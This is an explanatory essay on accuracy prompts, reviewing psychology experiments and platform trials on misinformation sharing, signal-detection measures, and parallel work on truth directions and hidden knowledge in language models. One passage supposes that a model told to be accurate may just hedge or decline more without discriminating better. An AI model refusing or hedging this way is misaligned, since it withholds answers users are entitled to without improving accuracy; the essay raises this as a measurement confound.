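# Accuracy Prompts for Human Readers and for Language Models: What Cues to Evaluate Truth Can Show

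## What is an accuracy prompt, and what could one show about a language model?

An accuracy prompt is a short cue that directs a person's attention to accuracy in general, without telling them which claims are true. Psychologists developed these prompts to reduce the spread of misinformation on social media, where people often share false news that they could have recognised as false. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive similar cues all the time when users and developers tell them to be accurate, to be honest, or to check a claim before answering. If the answers improve, the model may already have had the right information, the cue may have led the model to do extra work, or it may only have made the answers more cautious. How far to trust the result depends on which of these happened, and telling them apart requires careful definitions and measurement.

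### The experiment on people, and a counterpart for models

In March 2020, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues showed 856 American users of Facebook or Twitter 30 headlines about the pandemic, 15 true and 15 false, and asked how likely they would be to share each one (*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, 2020). A randomly chosen group had first rated the accuracy of one other headline, politically neutral and unrelated to COVID-19, in what the researchers presented as a pretest. This rating was the only treatment, and it taught participants nothing about the virus. Yet this group was more willing to share true headlines than false ones, while the control group showed no significant preference. This has become the standard design. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, which pools many such experiments, reports that the prompts increased the preference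 for sharing true headlines by an average of about 72% from a small baseline.

A companion study suggests why such a small cue could work. Some participants judged whether the same headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would share them. 32.4% more people were willing to share false headlines than to call them accurate.

The simplest comparison for a language model uses one claim in two forms. The first is the bare sentence "The city of Paris is in France." The second adds "Is the following correct?" before that sentence and "Answer:" after it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave both forms to four small models, each with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

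This only loosely matches the human experiment. A person rates one headline and then decides about others, but the model is asked about the same claim being tested, which changes the task as well as the emphasis. A general instruction to be accurate is closer to the human version, as is an honesty cue, which tells a model to be truthful, not to mislead, or not to withhold information. Another difference is that Poulis and colleagues studied the numbers inside the models rather than the models' answers.

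### From prompt to answer

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which recalculates every token's list, taking into account the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's list from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. According to Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, this takes billions of computations per word.

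The numbers in between are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity because they carry information that people can't read directly. Researchers often extract this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect a property, such as truth, from activations. The line along which the probe separates true from false statements is a truth direction, and Poulis and colleagues found that asking "Is the following correct?" changes this direction.

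The user sees only a model's output tokens, which can leave out a good deal of the information inside the model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how much. It collects many right and wrong answers to each factual question and scores each answer. It defines knowledge of a question as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, so 1 means a perfect ranking. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to words, or internal, based on a probe of its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any external score. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the internal score measured 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the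 model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Part of the gap may come from the probe's training, since the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores involved no such training.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also supply it in answer to plain questions, in two phrasings and in both directions. A model might name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig, but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. When they did not reason before answering, they could not recall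 25 to 33%.

Information of this kind is latent knowledge, which a person or model has and could use but does not express in a given answer. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* similarly attributes the effect of accuracy prompts on people to an ability to tell truth from falsehood that they already have but often don't use. A cue cannot bring out the remaining few per cent of Wikipedia facts, because the model never stored them.

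### Three explanations of a cue's effect

If a person or language model passes on fewer false claims after a cue, one explanation is that the cue revealed knowledge the responder already had. On this account, something else, such as the hope of "likes", determined the answer until the cue gave accuracy more weight. Sharing should then fall for false items that the responder can recognise as false, and hold steady or rise for true ones. Items the responder knows nothing about should stay as badly sorted as before. The change for each item should also follow what the responder already believed. Pennycook and colleagues tested this by comparing the prompt's effect on each headline with the headline's accuracy ratings from the companion study, and found a correlation of 0.76. The more accurate a headline had seemed, the more positive the prompt's effect on sharing it. An accuracy prompt could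 therefore increase sharing of a false headline that most people believe.

The second explanation is that the cue makes the responder do more work, and this further reasoning turns up something that was not at hand before. Here too, false items should lose support and true items should gain it, but the benefit can extend to unfamiliar claims if the responder can work them out from familiar facts. If the responder has no relevant facts to reason from, the extra effort doesn't help or leads to a confident mistake. The extra work also takes a person more time and usually requires a model to produce more text, and the gain should disappear if an experimenter prevents the extra steps.

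Extra work before answering can improve a language model's answers, even to questions of plain fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the cue "think step-by-step" raised factual recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of questions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that already reasons before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 20.6% with reasoning switched off and 26.2% with this filler. The filler contains no facts, and a single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the extra computation itself must have helped. Real reasoning did better still, largely because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer.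 When those facts were wrong, the final answer was more often wrong as well.

For models, these two explanations overlap. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. A cue that prompts this reasoning both makes the model do more work and reveals knowledge it already had. An experiment can still establish whether the improvement appears immediately or only after further steps.

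The third explanation is performance, meaning that the cue changes only caution, style or role. A survey participant who guesses that the study is about fake news may become wary of sharing anything, which is one reason Pennycook and colleagues disguised their prompt as a pretest. A model told to be accurate may hedge more, decline more often, or adopt the manner of a careful expert without getting better at telling which claims are true. If the cue only increases caution, acceptance falls for true, false and unknown items alike.

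### Measuring discrimination and caution

A count of false items shared cannot distinguish between these explanations. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that an intervention that made people distrust all news would look like a success by this measure. It could still do more harm than good, because true news is far more common than false. They recommend measuring discernment, which compares responses to true and false items. Sharing discernment is the rate of sharing true items minus the rate of sharing false ones. Someone who shares 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones has a sharing discernment of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Accuracy discernment is how much more accurate people rate true items than false ones.

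Discernment is a clear improvement, but it can also change when only the raters' caution has changed. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, illustrate this with essay marking. Higham had taught in Canada, where the average undergraduate essay gets about 70%. When he moved to Britain, he had to lower his average to about 62%, without changing his opinion of any essay. Ratings of headlines can shift in the same way. In their model of a seven-point scale, using the scale differently more than doubled the gap between ratings of true and false news, although the imagined raters' ability to tell the two apart stayed the same.

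Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, keeps the two things apart. It assumes that every item leaves the responder with some impression of truth, that true items leave a stronger impression on average, and that the responder shares whatever passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average impressions that true and false items leave. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. In the formulas, z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1:

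d′ = z(true shared) − z(false shared)

c = −½[z(true shared) + z(false shared)]

A d′ of zero means that the responder cannot tell true from false, and a higher c means more caution overall. An invented example shows the two measures at work. At baseline a group shares half of the true items and 40% of the false ones. Since z(50%) = 0 and z(40%) = −0.25, d′ is 0.25 and c is about 0.13. Two different cues then have these effects:

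| | True shared | False shared | Discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Cue A | 48% | 30% | 18 points | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Cue B | 38% | 29% | 9 points | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Both cues cut false sharing by at least ten points, and Cue B cut it slightly more. But only Cue A improved discrimination, which is people's ability to tell true items from false ones. Cue B reduced false sharing only by making people more cautious. Cue A also made people more cautious, so a higher c does not by itself show that a cue failed.

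In this example, discernment and d′ lead to the same conclusion, but they don't always. A group that shares 90% of true items and 85% of false ones has a discernment of 5 percentage points. If it became more cautious and shared 50% of true items and 40% of false ones, its discernment would double to 10 points while d′ stayed at about 0.25.

Real interventions have run into this difficulty. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games meant to make players resistant to fake news. They found that players answered "false" more often to all news after playing, with no gain in discrimination, much as with Cue B. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) later covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, on videos as well as games, and found that discrimination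 did improve. Studies that measure discrimination can therefore still disagree about whether it improves. People can also be cautious without being accurate. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe a study in which American partisans were much more cautious when deciding what to share than when judging what was true, but shared true and false political items about equally often.

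Higham and colleagues prefer a related score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Researchers who train probes on activations also use AUROC.

The same analysis applies to a language model if we replace "shared" with "called true". A cue that raises c without changing d′ has produced performance. A rise in d′ is more promising, but it is equally consistent with the cue revealing knowledge and with the model doing more work. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to control how much the model writes or computes before it answers. Even with that control, a rise in d′ can mislead. Suppose the false items in a test are all popular myths, and the cue leads the model to reject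 whatever sounds like one. Its d′ will rise even though it has used no knowledge of the claims themselves. An experimenter can check for this by including items that the model knows nothing about and cannot work out. If d′ rises on those too, the model is responding to how the false items sound.

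## How much do accuracy prompts change what people share?

Accuracy prompts make people slightly less willing to share false news and mostly don't change their willingness to share true news. In surveys, willingness to share false headlines falls by about a tenth. In trials that delivered the prompts as advertisements on Facebook and Twitter, people who had recently shared false news shared a few per cent less of it, and there was no measurable change among other users.

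### The gap and the first experiments

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, began by measuring the gap between which political headlines people judge accurate and which they would share. They recruited 1,015 Americans who said they would consider sharing political content, and showed them 36 headlines from social media. Half of the headlines were true. Half favoured the Democrats, and the other half favoured the Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge whether each headline was accurate or to say whether they would share it.

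People judging accuracy called true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, and a headline's political slant shifted their answers by 10.1 points. People deciding what to share chose true headlines 5.9 points more often than false ones, and political slant shifted their choices by 19.3 points. One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans thought it was accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it. Yet when asked how important it is to share only accurate content, participants most often answered "extremely important".

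The team then ran the standard accuracy-prompt experiment twice on 24 political headlines, with 727 people and then another 780 from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants who first rated one neutral headline for accuracy were less willing to share false headlines than the control groups were, by 5.5 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 5.8 in the second. Their willingness to share true headlines hardly differed from the control groups'. Their sharing discernment was 2.0 times as high as the control group's in the first experiment and 2.4 times as high in the second.

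These multiples sound large because the starting gap was small. In one of the experiments, the control group said they were likely to share about 33% of the true headlines and 28% of the false ones. With the prompt, the figures were 34% and 22%. These rounded percentages imply that d′ rose from about 0.14 to 0.36 and c from about 0.51 to 0.59, so people became better at separating true headlines from false ones and only a little more cautious about sharing.

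The researchers ran a third experiment to check whether any warm-up question would have the same effect, using 1,268 people who matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and region. Rating a headline's accuracy changed what people would share, as did answering a question about how important it is to share only accurate news, but rating how funny a headline was made no difference.

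### A field experiment on Twitter

People in a survey only say what they would share. To measure actual sharing, Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had previously posted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The message asked for an opinion on the accuracy of one non-political headline. The researchers randomly chose the day each user would receive it, so they could compare users in the 24 hours after the message with users who had not yet received theirs.

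The researchers scored each post by the news site it linked to, using fact-checkers' ratings from 0 to 1. Infowars scored 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The users' posts averaged 0.34 before the message, which raised the average by 0.007, or 2.1%. The increase was 4.8% when the researchers estimated it only for days on which users would have posted anyway. They also measured discernment as the number of links to mainstream sites minus the number to fake or highly partisan ones, and it was 2.8 times as high after the message. That increase amounted to about one link for every 17 days of a user's activity.

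The effect is small but fairly robust. The researchers analysed the data in 192 ways, and 82.3% of the analyses showed a significant improvement. However, they could only message users who had followed their accounts back. They also sent no comparison message on another subject, and an unexpected question from a stranger might make some people more careful whatever it is about. The site ratings are also crude, since an untrustworthy site can publish a true story.

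### Twenty experiments together

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled all 20 survey experiments that their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven were unpublished, and including them matters because researchers tend to publish their successes, so an average of published work alone can exaggerate an effect. Pennycook and Rand also analysed every experiment in the same way.

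The prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, from a baseline of 34.1, which is the 10% reduction that researchers often quote. Willingness to share true headlines rose by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. If the prompts had simply made people wary of all news, willingness to share true headlines should have fallen too.

Asking people to rate a single headline for accuracy reduced their sharing of false headlines by 8.2%. Other prompts had a similar effect, with a reduction of 11.0%. These included asking people how much they care about accuracy, telling them that most others care about it, and showing them a 30-second video. Repeating the rating task or combining it with other prompts reduced sharing of false headlines by 16.5%, but those experiments also differed in other ways.

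The prompts had similar effects on political and COVID-19 headlines. They improved discernment both on Mechanical Turk and in more representative samples, but more on Mechanical Turk. They also worked better on older, more reflective and more attentive people, and on sets of headlines for which the control group showed poor discernment.

All of this evidence comes from one research group, which often chose the headlines as well as the prompts. Pooling its studies makes the estimate more precise but can't show whether another group would get the same result.

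### Independent replications

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, repeated the 2020 COVID-19 experiment as part of a programme that checks published findings. They registered a two-stage plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the data. In the first stage, they tested 701 participants, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original, and found no significant effect (p = 0.67). They then recruited 882 more people, and the combined data showed a small improvement in discernment (p = 0.017).

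That second p-value is somewhat too low, because testing twice raises the chance of a false positive and the researchers did not correct for this. They also compared the two hypotheses directly and found the data only 1.7 times as likely with an effective prompt as with an ineffective one, which is weak evidence that the prompt works.

Discernment in the combined data was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, compared with 2.8 times in Pennycook and colleagues' original experiment. The ratio was lower because the control group was more discerning in the replication, while the prompted groups were about equally discerning in both studies. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people had become more alert to COVID-19 hoaxes as the pandemic went on, which would leave less room for a prompt to improve discernment. The replication also replaced some outdated headlines and used a different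 survey company.

The improvement had different sources in the two studies. In the original, people became more willing to share true headlines but no less willing to share false ones, although the team had predicted that willingness to share false headlines would fall. In the replication it did fall, and willingness to share true headlines did not rise. Most later experiments have matched the replication.

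In *Fighting the spread of COVID-19 misinformation in Kyrgyzstan, India, and the United States*, McChesney and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment in three countries. In Kyrgyzstan, they recruited 1,049 unpaid volunteers, mostly young women, through social media and found no significant effect. They then tested 703 people in India and 829 in the United States, adding a set of headlines about COVID-19 vaccines to the general set. By their criteria, the prompt reduced sharing of false headlines only in the general set in India and only in the vaccine set in the United States.

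This sounds contradictory, but the numbers behind it hardly differ. The table gives the change in willingness to share after a prompt, as a percentage of the full length of the response scale:

| Experiment | Participants | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First political experiment, 2021 | 727 | −5.5 | −0.2 |
| Second political experiment, 2021 | 780 | −5.8 | +0.7 |
| Twenty pooled experiments | 26,863 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
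| Independent replication, both stages | 1,583 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1,049 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| India, general headlines | 703 | −3.4 | −2.2 |
| India, vaccine headlines | 703 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| United States, general headlines | 829 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| United States, vaccine headlines | 829 | −3.4 | −0.2 |

Willingness to share false headlines fell every time. The four results from India and the United States range only from 2.8 to 3.4 points, and some happened to pass the researchers' test while others just missed it. McChesney and colleagues think a very small effect is the most likely explanation for their mixed results.

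The last column is more useful for telling whether people became more discerning or just more cautious about sharing. In the original group's experiments, sharing of true headlines stayed level. In the independent experiments it fell slightly each time, though always by less than sharing of false headlines. The fall was negligible in the United States sample and half as large as the fall for false headlines in the replication. In India it was about two-thirds as large, so much of the effect there looks like general caution.

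None of these decreases in the sharing of true headlines is statistically significant on its own. But McChesney and colleagues used one-sided tests for an increase, which cannot detect a decrease. A two-sided test of the general headlines in India would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is suggestive at most.

A much larger international study by Arechar and colleagues was more encouraging. Among over 34,000 people in 16 countries, an accuracy prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4%, according to Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*. This is close to the 10% from the American experiments, so the effect is not limited to the United States. The 9.4% is an average, though, so the prompt may have had little effect in some countries.

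### Do the prompts work on conservatives?

Roozenbeek and colleagues found a significant improvement among Democrats but not among Republicans. However, the difference between the parties was not significant when they tested it directly. A small effect can reach significance in one group and miss it in another by chance. Rathje and colleagues argued in 2022, from their own meta-analysis, that the prompts have little to no effect on American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand found no significant difference by ideology in their 20 experiments, although conservatives were less discerning to begin with.

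The two sides eventually agreed to settle the question together. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel and colleagues combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants. The answer could depend on how researchers define a conservative, which participants they exclude and which prompts they count, so the team preregistered 70 analyses that combined these choices in different ways.

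The prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses. In half of the analyses, political leaning significantly changed the size of the effect. The difference was clearest for the standard task of rating one headline, which improved discernment more among Democrats than among Republicans. Pennycook and colleagues' first two political experiments show the same pattern, with discernment rising by 6.9 points among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. Accuracy prompts therefore do work on conservatives, but the most widely tested prompt probably works less well on them.

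### A more realistic feed

In most of these experiments, half of the headlines are false, and participants must decide about every one. On social media, false news is a small part of what people see, and they scroll past most posts without deciding anything. The effect of a prompt might wear off before the next false story appears.

One experiment tested an accuracy prompt on 1,387 Americans using a simulated social media feed. False headlines made up 50%, 20% or 12.5% of the posts, and the 12.5% version also included ordinary personal posts. Participants could like, share, comment or scroll on, and the instructions encouraged them to gain followers. The prompt was stronger than usual. It told participants outright to consider accuracy, said that more than 80% of Americans think it very important to share only accurate content, and then asked them to rate a headline.

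The prompt lowered the odds of sharing a false headline by about 30% and had no significant effect on true ones. It worked at least as well when false headlines were rare. The improvement in discernment was significant in feeds where 20% or 12.5% of headlines were false and narrowly missed significance where 50% were false, though the three results were too close to rank. The prompt did not make people more discerning about which headlines they liked. This also matters if a platform promotes posts that attract likes.

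An earlier experiment with a mixed feed found a smaller effect. Its 72 posts included 12 false headlines and 12 true ones, and the rest were social posts. Accuracy prompts slightly improved sharing discernment, but neither the change in false sharing nor the change in true sharing was statistically significant on its own. The later experiment may have found a larger effect because it used a stronger prompt.

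### Advertisements on Facebook and Twitter

The largest tests took place on the platforms themselves, where most people did not know they were in an experiment. Lin and colleagues report two, one by researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, and one by academics on Twitter.

The Facebook trial ran in early 2023 with 33,043,471 American users. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 accuracy prompts in place of ordinary advertisements. Some prompts gave tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others were nine-second videos that encouraged people to check for accuracy. Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or its own software had flagged it.

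The main result covers the roughly 2.1 million people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial. In the hour after the first prompt, 2.19% of those in the control group shared misinformation, compared with 2.13% of those in the treatment group, a relative reduction of 2.6%. Meta had to reach about 1,750 of these people to prevent one of them from sharing misinformation in that hour.

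The prompt had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of users, who had shared no misinformation in the previous week and so had almost nothing to cut back. Across all 33 million users, the proportion who posted misinformation in the hour fell from about 0.213% to 0.209%.

The Twitter trial had far fewer participants but used far more prompts per person. Its three experiments together covered 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, posts about the "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccine rules. The researchers assigned the treatment group about three video advertisements a day for at least eight days, using 50 versions so that people would not start ignoring them.

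Sharing of low-quality content fell by 3.7% relative to the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment group saw any of the advertisements, and for those who did, Lin and colleagues estimate a reduction of 6.3%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Lin and colleagues also ran a fourth experiment, not included in the 75,763 users, on 81,290 less active people who had not recently shared low-quality content. The advertisements had no significant effect on them, and when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the overall reduction fell to under 1% and was no longer significant. They argue that a prompt can't prevent sharing that would not have happened anyway, and the Facebook results support them. But the 3.7% and 6.3% figures apply only to active sharers, so a platform that showed the prompts to everyone should expect a much smaller average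 effect.

The advertisements did not greatly reduce people's other sharing. Among Facebook users who had recently shared misinformation, misinformation posts fell by about 3% and other posts by a non-significant 0.6%. On Twitter, other sharing fell by 0.4%, which was also not significant. In both trials, misinformation fell significantly more than other sharing, which counts against the idea that people shared less of everything. This is weaker evidence than the surveys provide that people were telling true news from false, because "other posts" can include holiday photographs as well as true news. On Twitter, the proportion of posts that were low-quality did not change significantly.

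Reductions of this size are normal for online advertising, which people can easily ignore. In a follow-up survey on Facebook, the prompts raised the share of users who remembered thinking about accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also point out that the total effect on a network could be larger than the effect on each user, because followers can't pass on posts that a user doesn't share, though neither trial measured this total effect.

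### How quickly the effect fades

In their replication, Roozenbeek and colleagues found hints that the prompt mainly affected the first several of the 30 headlines, although the overall decline in its effect just missed significance (p = 0.052). In eight of Pennycook and Rand's experiments, the prompt improved discernment by 6.5 points over the first four headlines and 4.5 points over the rest, so its effect weakened a little but lasted to the end of the survey. In the simulated feed with the fewest false headlines, the prompted and unprompted groups shared similar numbers of them by the end, but this decline in the prompt's effect could also have been chance.

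A survey session lasts only minutes, but the Facebook trial ran for three weeks. Over that full period, 72.5% of recent misinformation sharers shared misinformation again, whether or not they had seen the prompts. An average of one prompt a week had no measurable effect. On Twitter, where the advertisements continued throughout, the effect did not weaken over campaigns of 8 to 22 days. People seem to need frequent reminders, so a lasting change in their habits is unlikely.

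The choice of time window can also create an apparent effect. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes two advertising campaigns aimed at 967,640 users of Twitter (now X). The advertisements taught people to recognise emotional manipulation and were not accuracy prompts. They made no meaningful difference to what people shared, possibly because the platform's imprecise targeting made the groups less distinct. Yet the researchers could get significant effects, some in opposite directions, by measuring over one hour, six hours or 24 hours. An hour is a reasonable window for a reminder that people soon forget, but the Facebook result would be more convincing if it also held over two hours or six.

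## Why do the prompts work on people?

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, attribute the effect of accuracy prompts to limited attention. They argue that people can often recognise false news and don't want to share it, but that social media draws their attention to other things. A feed mixes news with family photographs and cat videos, for which accuracy doesn't matter, and it shows how many people liked each post. On this account, a prompt makes people consider accuracy without changing what they believe or care about.

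### A model of limited attention

Pennycook and colleagues turned this idea into a model of how much a person expects to gain from sharing a headline, which economists call its utility. The version they fitted to data uses three features of a headline:

U = −a_F β_F F + a_P β_P P + a_H β_H H

F is how false the headline seems to the reader, P is how well it suits their politics, and H is how funny it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The β terms are preferences, meaning how much the reader cares about each feature. The a terms are attention, and each is 1 if the reader is considering that feature and 0 if not. In the model, people can consider only two of the three features at once. In the simplest version of the model, the reader shares the headline if U is above zero.

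Take a funny headline that flatters the reader's party and the reader would recognise as false, so F, P and H are all 1. Suppose the reader cares most about accuracy (β_F = 1), slightly less about politics (β_P = 0.8) and hardly at all about humour (β_H = 0.1). The last column shows an equally funny and flattering headline that seems true, so F is 0.

| The reader considers | False headline | True headline |
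|---|---|---|
| Politics and humour | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, share | 0.9, share |
| Accuracy and politics | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, don't share | 0.8, share |
| Accuracy and humour | −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, don't share | 0.1, share |

The reader's beliefs and preferences are the same in every row, but their decision about the false headline changes when they consider accuracy. If a prompt raises the chance of considering accuracy from 40% to 50%, the chance of sharing the false headline falls from 60% to 50%. The reader shares the true headline either way, which matches the usual finding that prompts reduce sharing of false headlines and leave sharing of true ones about the same.

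A reader who cared more about politics and humour than about accuracy would share the false headline in every row, with or without a prompt. A prompt would also make no difference in the standard economic model, where people always consider everything. The limited-attention model also explains why asking people to rate how funny a headline was had no effect on sharing. People gave humour little weight, so thinking about it didn't change their decisions.

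Pennycook and colleagues fitted a smoother version of the model, in which higher utility makes sharing more likely, to their second and third political experiments. They used other people's ratings of how true, partisan and funny each headline seemed. The model's predictions correlated with actual answers at 0.86 and 0.80. Participants cared about accuracy at least as much as about politics. Without a prompt, they considered accuracy an estimated 40% of the time in one experiment and 60% in the other.

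Those percentages are uncertain because they depend on the model's assumptions. The researchers also tried a variant of the model in which people pay more attention to what they care about. It fitted the data exactly as well as the main model but lowered the 40% estimate to 7%. Another variant, in which people weigh every feature but some more heavily than others, fitted only slightly worse. The data therefore can't show how often people overlook accuracy, or whether they ignore it completely.

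The fitting also assumed that prompts leave preferences unchanged, so it could not test that assumption. Better evidence comes from a question at the end of the experiments about how important it was to people to share only accurate news. Those who had seen the prompt rated this no more important than the control group did. *Understanding and reducing the spread of misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the same research, reports that adjusting for these answers left the prompt's effect virtually unchanged.

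### Are people confused, or do they not care?

Belief in false news can't fully explain why people share it. Participants judged 18.2% of the false headlines that favoured their own party to be accurate, but would have considered sharing 37.4%.

Some of this gap may come from the wording of the questions. The accuracy question began "To the best of your knowledge", while the sharing question began "Would you consider". *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (Bell and Buchner, 2024) found that people separated true from false claims better when the sharing question also asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. The phrase may itself act as an accuracy prompt, which would fit the limited-attention account, but the size of the gap still depends partly on how the questions are worded.

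Pennycook and colleagues tried to measure how much false sharing comes from inattention, confusion and preference. They recruited 710 people and had one group rate the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it, so that nobody could overlook accuracy. This group shared about half as many false headlines as the control group, and the researchers attributed the 51.2% reduction to inattention. Headlines that people shared after rating them accurate made up another 33.1%, which the researchers counted as confusion. The remaining 15.8% were headlines that people shared despite rating them inaccurate, which fits preference.

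The 51.2% may be too high. Some people who would knowingly share false news may have held back because it is awkward to call a headline false and then immediately offer to share it, and the calculation counts them as inattentive. The researchers also devised this analysis after running the experiment, and the difference between inattention and confusion was not statistically significant. Even so, having people rate every headline removed about half of false sharing, while the standard brief prompt at the start typically removes about a tenth.

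In the first two political experiments, the prompt improved discernment more for headlines that suited a person's politics than for headlines favouring the other party. This is evidence against the explanation that people know the news is false but care more about helping their party. If that were the main reason they shared it, prompts should do little for headlines that suit their politics.

The limited-attention model implies that prompts should have little effect on people who don't care about accuracy, yet the 20 pooled experiments found no robust link between the effect and how much people said they valued accuracy. What people say may be a poor measure of how much they care. In the original survey, those who said accurate sharing was very or extremely important would still have considered sharing 27.7% of the false headlines.

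### Norms, reputation and the experimenter

A question about accuracy could also suggest that other people disapprove of sharing false news. In their second political experiment, Pennycook and colleagues asked participants how much their friends cared about sharing only accurate content. The prompt did not change these answers, and it still improved discernment when the researchers adjusted for the answers. Pennycook and Rand add that just telling people that others value accuracy was not very effective.

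Stronger messages about norms can work. Prike, Butler and Ecker (2024), in *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment*, told participants in a social media simulation that most people don't share misinformation and that sharing it is wrong. The message reduced belief in false claims and made people better at telling true claims from false ones. But the message is a moral instruction, and asking people to rate one neutral headline gives them no such instruction.

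Concern for reputation is a more serious rival explanation. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) compared several measures on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections, including fact-checks and an extra click to confirm a post. Making users aware of misinformation worked best, as they shared fewer false posts and more true ones. In the researchers' model, such measures can work partly by reminding people that their reputation is at stake.

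An explanation based on attention allows for different reasons to care about accuracy. In Pennycook and colleagues' equation, β_F measures how much a person dislikes sharing misleading content, whether from respect for the truth or from fear of looking gullible. A prompt would reduce the sharing of misleading content in either case. Testing prompts on anonymous accounts, whose owners have less reputation to lose, could help separate the two motives.

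Participants might also share less false news because they guess that the researchers want them to. The pretest disguise makes this less likely, and the people in the Twitter experiment did not know they were in a study. In that experiment, the message improved the quality of the news that people retweeted without comment, but not of the news they shared with a comment. Limited attention would explain this difference, because people who write a comment have probably already thought about the story. It is harder to see why a wish to please someone would affect only retweets.

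### More thought, or different thought?

Prompts could also work by making people think for longer, rather than by helping them make better use of what they already know. In *Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior*, Lin, Bear and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities by analysing both the decisions and the response times of 5,633 people in six accuracy-prompt experiments. Lin, Pennycook and Rand published this research in *Cognition* in 2023.

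A drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence moves up and down between a boundary for sharing and one for not sharing, and the person decides when it reaches either. The distance to the boundaries represents caution, or how much evidence the person needs. The drift rate is how fast, on average, the evidence moves towards one side. If a headline's truth strongly influences the drift rate, the evidence moves quickly towards "share" for true headlines and towards "don't share" for false ones.

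Caution and drift rate can both improve decisions, but they have different effects on time. In the simplest version of the model, with boundaries at distance b on either side of the starting point, drift rate v and a standard amount of noise:

Chance of the better decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vb))

Average time = (b / v) × tanh(vb)

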